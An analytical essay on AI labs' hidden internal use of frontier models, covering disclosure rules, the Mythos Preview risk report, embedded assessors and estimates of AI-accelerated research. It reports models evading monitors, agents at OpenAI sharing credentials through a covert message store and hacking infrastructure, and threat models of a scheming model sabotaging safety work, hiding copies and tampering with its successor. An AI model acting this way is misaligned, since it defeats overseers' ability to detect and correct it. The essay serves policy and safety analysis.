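Kwon and Casper point out that neither act defines "extensively". They also criticise the reliance on fixed reporting dates. A lab might assess a system in January, then spend February training it further and connecting it to other tools. If the lab judges each change minor, it doesn't have to tell the regulator until the next summary, by which time the system could be very different.

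Quarterly summaries can also miss a model's entire period of secret use. If Mythos Preview hadn't leaked, Anthropic's staff would have used it for 42 days before the public heard of it. A quarter has about 91 days, so if a 42-day period starts on a random date, the chance that it includes a reporting date is about 46%. In more than half of such cases, the regulator would learn of the model no earlier than the public. The summaries are more useful for long delays, since a model hidden for ten months would be in use on at least three reporting dates.

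The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this reaches most internal systems, though the boundaries are untested. The accompanying code of practice asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But the detailed reports on what a model can do aren't due until the developer places it on the market, so for a model that stays internal, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety process.

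Kwon and Casper see a deeper problem with the power to demand documents. A regulator can ask for material about a model only if it knows the model exists. For an internal system, that knowledge usually has to come from the company or from an employee willing to take a risk.

Charnock and colleagues find a more practical problem, which is that the rules are vague about what labs must disclose. They propose a list of questions for labs to answer every 90 days, or sooner if something important changes. One of the most important is about the gap between internal and public models. Another is what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They accept that some answers would help competitors, for example by revealing a new training run long before release, and suggest giving those answers only to regulators or trusted assessors.

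They also think labs have little incentive to mislead, because others can later hold a lab's published framework against it. This works only if someone eventually finds out what happened inside the lab, which is least likely for a model the lab never releases.

### Whether the February risk report should have covered Mythos

On February 24, 2026, the day its staff got Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. It also published the first Risk Report under that policy, in which the most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. The policy requires a Risk Report to cover every model the company has released, and any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

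The case for including Mythos rests on the word "could". Anthropic was concerned enough about this model to hold a review it had never held before. Testers in that review found the model better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without a monitoring system detecting them. In April, Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment very low, but higher than for any earlier model.

However, the review had recommended going ahead, and none of the serious incidents had happened yet. The policy leaves the judgement to Anthropic, which may have decided in good faith on February 24 that the extra risk wasn't significant. The shared date looks odd but proves little, because a company that wanted to keep the model out of the report could have avoided suspicion by giving the model to staff a day or two later.

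Anthropic's omission probably complied with the letter of its policy, since the company decides for itself when the condition is met. But the omission is hard to defend as a matter of openness, because Anthropic was worried enough about the model to require an unprecedented check before employees could use it. Readers of a risk report would expect at least a sentence about such a model.

A fuller report might still have misled readers. If Anthropic had described Mythos that day, it would have had only the results of the 24-hour review, which missed the most worrying behaviour. An update a few weeks later would have been more useful, but the policy required one only if Anthropic released a significantly more capable model. Between February 24 and April 7, Anthropic could use Mythos throughout the company without having to report on it publicly.

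### Assessors inside the labs

Outside assessors can fill part of this gap. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues call this the first assessment of internal risks across several companies. David Rein, a METR researcher, also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

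In the autumn such access became more permanent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each group works on an agreed range of questions and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

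An assessor working inside a lab might have known about Mythos in February and could have asked why the Risk Report left it out. That is an improvement on a quarterly summary that nobody can check. But the comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because banks can't refuse examiners, whereas the labs chose their assessors and agreed the terms with them.

When outside assessors have access to an unreleased model, somebody outside the company learns of it sooner, which matters for safety. But the public learns of it sooner only if the assessors are free to mention it. A lab could consider the model's existence confidential, and a delay in publication could last until the model is no longer secret.

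### Why labs announce models they aren't selling

Labs have often told the public about unreleased models when no law required it, partly for prestige. A lab that proves a famous theorem with an unreleased model gets credit as soon as it publishes. If it waited until the model was on sale, a rival might publish first.

Announcements also help with hiring. Researchers who want to work with the strongest models have to guess which lab has them, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a strong hint. An impressive result also suggests to investors that the next product will be better. This mattered in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and its growth had slowed.

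Unreleased models can also help to sell released ones. The files that Nolan examined included Anthropic's plans to win large customers at a private retreat in an English manor house, where the heads of European companies would get to try unreleased Claude capabilities.

Some announcements serve as warnings. In the leaked draft, Anthropic planned to give Mythos to defenders early so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It could hardly recruit dozens of organisations without explaining why. The December statement on cryptography likewise gave companies a reason to change their systems while the methods were still secret.

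These motives make it unlikely that a leading lab would keep every strong model completely hidden for years. They are a much less reliable guide to what staff are using at any given moment. A lab gains prestige from a proof, but little from announcing that a new model now does half of its training team's work, and none from publishing when that began. Labs also make announcements when they have results to show, and researchers may quietly use a model for months to build the next one without producing a result the lab wants to publish until the next model is finished.

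## What this means for hidden use and automated AI research

A lab that secretly uses one model to build the next may harm nobody, but Stix and colleagues describe two ways it could. In one, the model has goals that its developers didn't intend, and it shapes its successors to share them. In the other, the model follows instructions, but only a few people give them, and nobody outside the company knows how capable it has become.

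### A model that shapes its successors

A model is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. This can happen because training rewarded the wrong behaviour, or because a model that behaved well in training acts differently in real use. Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, which they define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". A scheming model would behave well whenever it expected someone to check, so ordinary tests could miss the scheming.

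In one example, a lab tells a model to improve AI research. The model soon cuts the cost of training to a third, and the impressed developers give it more computing power and less supervision. But ethics reviews and legal checks slow its work, and it gets better results when it quietly works around them. Training rewards those results, which reinforces the habit. In time the model might alter the software that monitors it, hide copies of itself or sabotage safety research. It might also tamper with the training of its successor, in which case switching off the original wouldn't solve the problem.

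An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had some of these features. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it in *Import AI 468*. Agents that OpenAI was training found they could write files to a shared software store and began leaving messages there for one another. They exchanged login credentials and techniques, attacked OpenAI's infrastructure, and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Clark thinks the agents were doing whatever helped them complete their tasks, rather than setting out to betray OpenAI.

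Clark also repeats Mowshowitz's conclusion that OpenAI kept training the same model, which had spent months learning with access to the message board. If so, later versions could have kept the habits the agents picked up there. Clark works for a competitor and had no inside knowledge, and he urged OpenAI to explain what it had done. OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security and monitoring.

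A misaligned model could do this kind of damage in the time it takes to influence the training of one successor, which could be weeks if it already writes training code or produces training data. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public got an equally capable model. Release doesn't remove the danger, because the lab keeps using the model for research, but it gives many more people a chance to notice that something is wrong. However, customers can't let the model edit the lab's training code, so they may never see how it behaves with that access.

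### Power in a few hands

For the other threat, Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model. They could use it to write propaganda, find people's psychological weaknesses or plan cyberattacks. An ordinary coup needs many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plot, but a coup that relied on AI agents would need very few. A company could also gain power without a plot, if a government came to depend on its systems for intelligence or military work.

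Outsiders might see little of this. If a lab progressed through better software on chips it already owned, it wouldn't need to build new data centres that anyone could notice.

At the present pace of progress, this group would need far more than a few weeks' head start. It would need a decisive lead over the best systems that rival labs and governments have, which may be much better than anything on sale, and time to use that lead. If three labs have similar internal models, all three may be far ahead of the public, yet none may be able to overpower the others. The threat therefore requires either a long lag or very fast research.

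Announcing that the model exists wouldn't necessarily stop such a group. Outsiders would also have to know who could use it, for what, and with which safeguards removed.

### How much a short lag can hide

Suppose that models normally improve by *r* points a year on some index of capability, that AI makes this progress *s* times as fast, and that a lab uses each model internally for *L* years before releasing it. The lab's internal model will then be ahead of its public one by

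*H* = *r* × *s* × *L*.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a four-month lag hides about 5 points of progress (14 ÷ 3). The table gives the hidden progress, in points, for other lags and speeds.

| Lag | Normal pace | Twice as fast | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
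| Four months | 5 | 9 | 14 | 47 |
| Twelve months | 14 | 28 | 42 | 140 |

About eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. At the normal pace of progress, a lab that waits four months before releasing a model hides less progress than that. At ten times the pace, it would hide nearly six times that gap, and even a lab that waited only six weeks for routine testing would hide twice the gap.

These numbers are rough. Epoch's trend began in September 2024, so it already includes some help from AI. A point on the index may also matter much more at one level of ability than at another. And labs might respond to faster progress by releasing models more often. A lab that released a model every time it gained five points would keep the gap at five, but at ten times the normal pace it would have to release one every 13 days. It would be very hard to test a model and build its safeguards in that time.

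Stix and colleagues illustrate such speeds by starting from an estimate that better algorithms make AI training three times as efficient each year. They then suppose that AI triples this yearly gain to nine times. A year's progress would then take six months, because two threefold gains make a ninefold gain. In the table's terms, this doubles the pace. Tripling the pace would make training 27 times as efficient in a year and fit a year's progress into four months.

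### How much faster research has become

Labs have published a good deal about how much of their research AI does. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

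Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and perfect supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

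Choosing what to do next is harder for AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest a next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still decide what to study and which results to pursue.

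Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is an attempt to track all of this work, including the parts that are hard to measure. It lists more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch rates each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction; and at 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Anthropic's account of its coding would suggest a rating of about 4 on this scale, and its account of choosing research goals would suggest a much lower one.

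The ratings are Epoch's own judgements, and an average could be misleading because a few tasks that AI can't do might delay all the others. OpenAI sorted the text its research agents produce into the same six groups. The agents' output grew in every group between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total.

The best evidence on how much faster the models themselves are improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

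Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution alone would make it about 1.8 times the old pace. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

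The figure is uncertain. Other analyses of the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, a doubling of the pace is plausible, and a four-month lag would then hide about nine points instead of five.

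### What outsiders could see

Someone who looked only at released models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models' scores are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation. By keeping these models internal, Anthropic also hid evidence of how fast it was progressing.

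Anthropic's public statements about how much AI speeds up research were less worrying than its private ones. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September Anthropic described Fable 5.1's effect on its research as "in line with current trends", which was not reassuring if the trend itself had become steeper.

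The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had also criticised the February report for relying on a weak staff survey and for overlooking how much research might speed up before AI fully automated it.

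### Whether chips or ideas will run out

The tenfold column in the table would require an enormous increase in research ability. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why even a doubling is harder than it sounds. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms. Let these add *c* and *a* to the yearly pace of progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and the overall pace doubles, then the new rate of algorithmic progress, *a*′, must satisfy

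*c* + *a*′ = 2(*c* + *a*), so *a*′ ÷ *a* = 2 + *c* ÷ *a*.

If algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast. If algorithms contributed twice as much, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also arrives at a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' work and chips for experiments matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If the number of chips stays the same, researchers must work nine times as fast to triple algorithmic progress. Her full range is four to nine times as fast. She raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up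 of about 12.

By the same reasoning, if the two sources of progress used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress would have to be 19 times as fast as before to make *overall* progress ten times as fast. That would require researchers to work about 360 times as fast.

They might get there if AI improvements feed on themselves. Stix and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Eth and Davidson, which found it plausible that AI progress could keep accelerating through software alone. A simplified version shows what this depends on. Suppose AIs do all the research, and that doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Each time the total research done so far doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

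2^((1 − *r*) ÷ *r*)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, this is about 0.79. A doubling that takes four months leads to another in 3.2 months and a third in 2.5. If *r* is 0.7, ideas are getting harder to find faster than the AI workforce is growing, and the same doublings take 4, 5.4 and 7.2 months. So the speed-up feeds on itself only if *r* is above 1.

This version leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which critics such as Erdil and Barnett see as the main limit. If their estimate from American factories also holds for AI research, extra researchers alone could make algorithmic progress at most about five times as fast. If algorithms and computing power had been contributing equally, overall progress would then be at most about three times as fast as before. Labs could not reach the pace in the tenfold column until they had many more chips. Better software could ease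 this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, except for tests that only work at full scale.

METR's doubling doesn't settle the argument. With researchers working ten times as fast, Cotra's model gives 3.2 times the algorithmic progress and the factory figure gives 2.4. Either could roughly double overall progress, given how uncertain all the inputs are. The two models would clearly diverge only later, as the pace approached three times the old one.

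People could also limit how much AI speeds up research. At Anthropic, AI now writes so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles disappear. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

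Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of scores from one company is too little evidence for much confidence in that date. But even the critics' figure is compatible with a further rise to three times the old pace, and at that speed a lag of only four months would hide 14 points of progress.

### The dispute over delaying release

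When a lab finds that a model is dangerous, it usually delays the release. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this can increase the danger, because the lab keeps using the model for research. If a misaligned model builds its successor during the delay, a safety test just before the successor's release comes too late. By then the successor may be able to hide its goals, and competitors' progress may push the lab to release it anyway.

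The essay also argues for public access to models. Access lets people study them, use them for safety research and see how capable AI has become, and it spreads power. If the public gets only models that are months behind, governments may not realise how urgent the situation is until it is too late to respond. The essay therefore recommends delaying release only if the lab also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it favours public release before labs use them for that research.

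The main objection is that people may misuse a powerful model. According to the essay, delaying release probably reduces this danger in the short term but is unlikely to help for long. A series of small releases gives people time to adapt, while a long delay followed by a large jump could leave them unprepared. Narayanan similarly argued to Cotra that if weak models spread first, society can build up an "immune system" before stronger ones arrive.

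For a model whose main danger is finding software flaws, a short delay before public release seems worthwhile because it gives defenders a head start. In the first weeks of its limited release, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and Anthropic reported that defenders were finding flaws faster than they could fix them. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have looked for the same flaws before anyone had repaired them. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that Anthropic should still have released Mythos soon after training it, because the risk of a global catastrophe was low. But a wave of attacks on hospitals and power companies could do terrible damage without being a global catastrophe.

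The other objection is that releasing models helps rival labs, which speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's margin. The essay describes this as possibly the biggest drawback of release, though its author guesses that the benefits are larger.

A lab can try to avoid the problem by restricting the public version, as Anthropic did by passing Fable 5 users' requests for frontier AI development to an Opus model. The original safeguard instead weakened Fable 5's own answers without telling users, which could have led outside researchers to mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. Both versions of the safeguard slow rivals a little, but they also preserve the gap between internal and public models in AI research, the ability that is the essay's main concern.

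The two sides are partly arguing about different models. Delaying release makes the most sense when a model would be dangerous if outsiders could use it and adds little to research. The case for delay is weakest when a model greatly speeds up research, because the lab will use it for that whether or not anyone else has access.

### Opening up internal models

Narayanan and Cotra disagree about how suddenly AI will change the world, but both support making labs reveal how they use it internally. Cotra proposed looking at labs' own productivity trials, records of how staff use AI, and the decisions left to AI. Narayanan thought this transparency would restrict companies much less than limits on open models.

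Stix and colleagues want labs to write a system card before they use a highly capable model internally, and to share it with selected staff and government agencies. They suggest that governments could offer help with energy or security in return. OpenAI agrees that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Clark describes seven groups of proposals by IFP, a think tank, one of which is on transparency. Mowshowitz would like Congress to obtain METR's unredacted report.

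This would do more about the dangers of internal use than another test before release, because regulators would hear about a model while it was still building its successor. Regulators need to know how fast research is going as well as which models exist, because a list of unreleased models would not have shown that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

A stricter rule would require a lab to share the model itself with researchers at rival labs as soon as its own staff began using it. In the earlier example, Alder could no longer pull ahead of Birch by keeping its model private, so it would have less reason to rush to automate research. One company would also find it harder to get far ahead of the others. But Birch could let Alder pay to develop the best research model and then use it to catch up, and weaker labs would start competing again. Alder might also give Birch a worse version or charge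 an absurd price. Sharing the model with a few independent evaluators instead would bring many of the safety benefits without speeding up competitors.

Transparency doesn't always make it easier for labs to slow down. Clark summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia about two firms developing a technology that could ruin them both. Each would like to stop, but only after seeing the other do so. Better information makes it less risky to stop first, because a sensible rival will soon find out and follow. But it also means a firm loses less by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in transparency can make them less likely to stop early, while a large one makes them more likely to. If they hardly trust each other, they keep racing until disaster happens.

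### What commercial pressure changes

Customers and competitors mainly affect the lag, *L*. Holding back a model that would sell well becomes very expensive once a rival has something similar, so a lab in a close race is unlikely to keep such a model to itself for a year. If competition cuts the lag from 12 months to two while research is running at three times its normal pace, hidden progress falls from 42 points to seven. This makes a secret seizure of power much harder. A large lab also needs investors and recruits, which makes it hard to conceal its best work completely.

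Commercial pressure does much less to stop a misaligned model from shaping its successors. Labs use their models before they sell them, and two months of internal use is enough time for a misaligned model to influence the next one. Sales also give a lab little reason to make internal use safer. Stix and colleagues point out that a lab protects its reputation by making its products reliable, but has weaker incentives to fix failures that only its staff will see.

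Sales can also increase *s*, the speed of research, because the revenue buys more chips for researchers. If competition halves a lab's lag from four months to two, but revenue doubles its research speed, the lab hides as much progress as before.

Competition can even make labs more secretive about how quickly AI is improving itself. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab with no rivals would have had less reason to hide that information, and the public might have learned much more.
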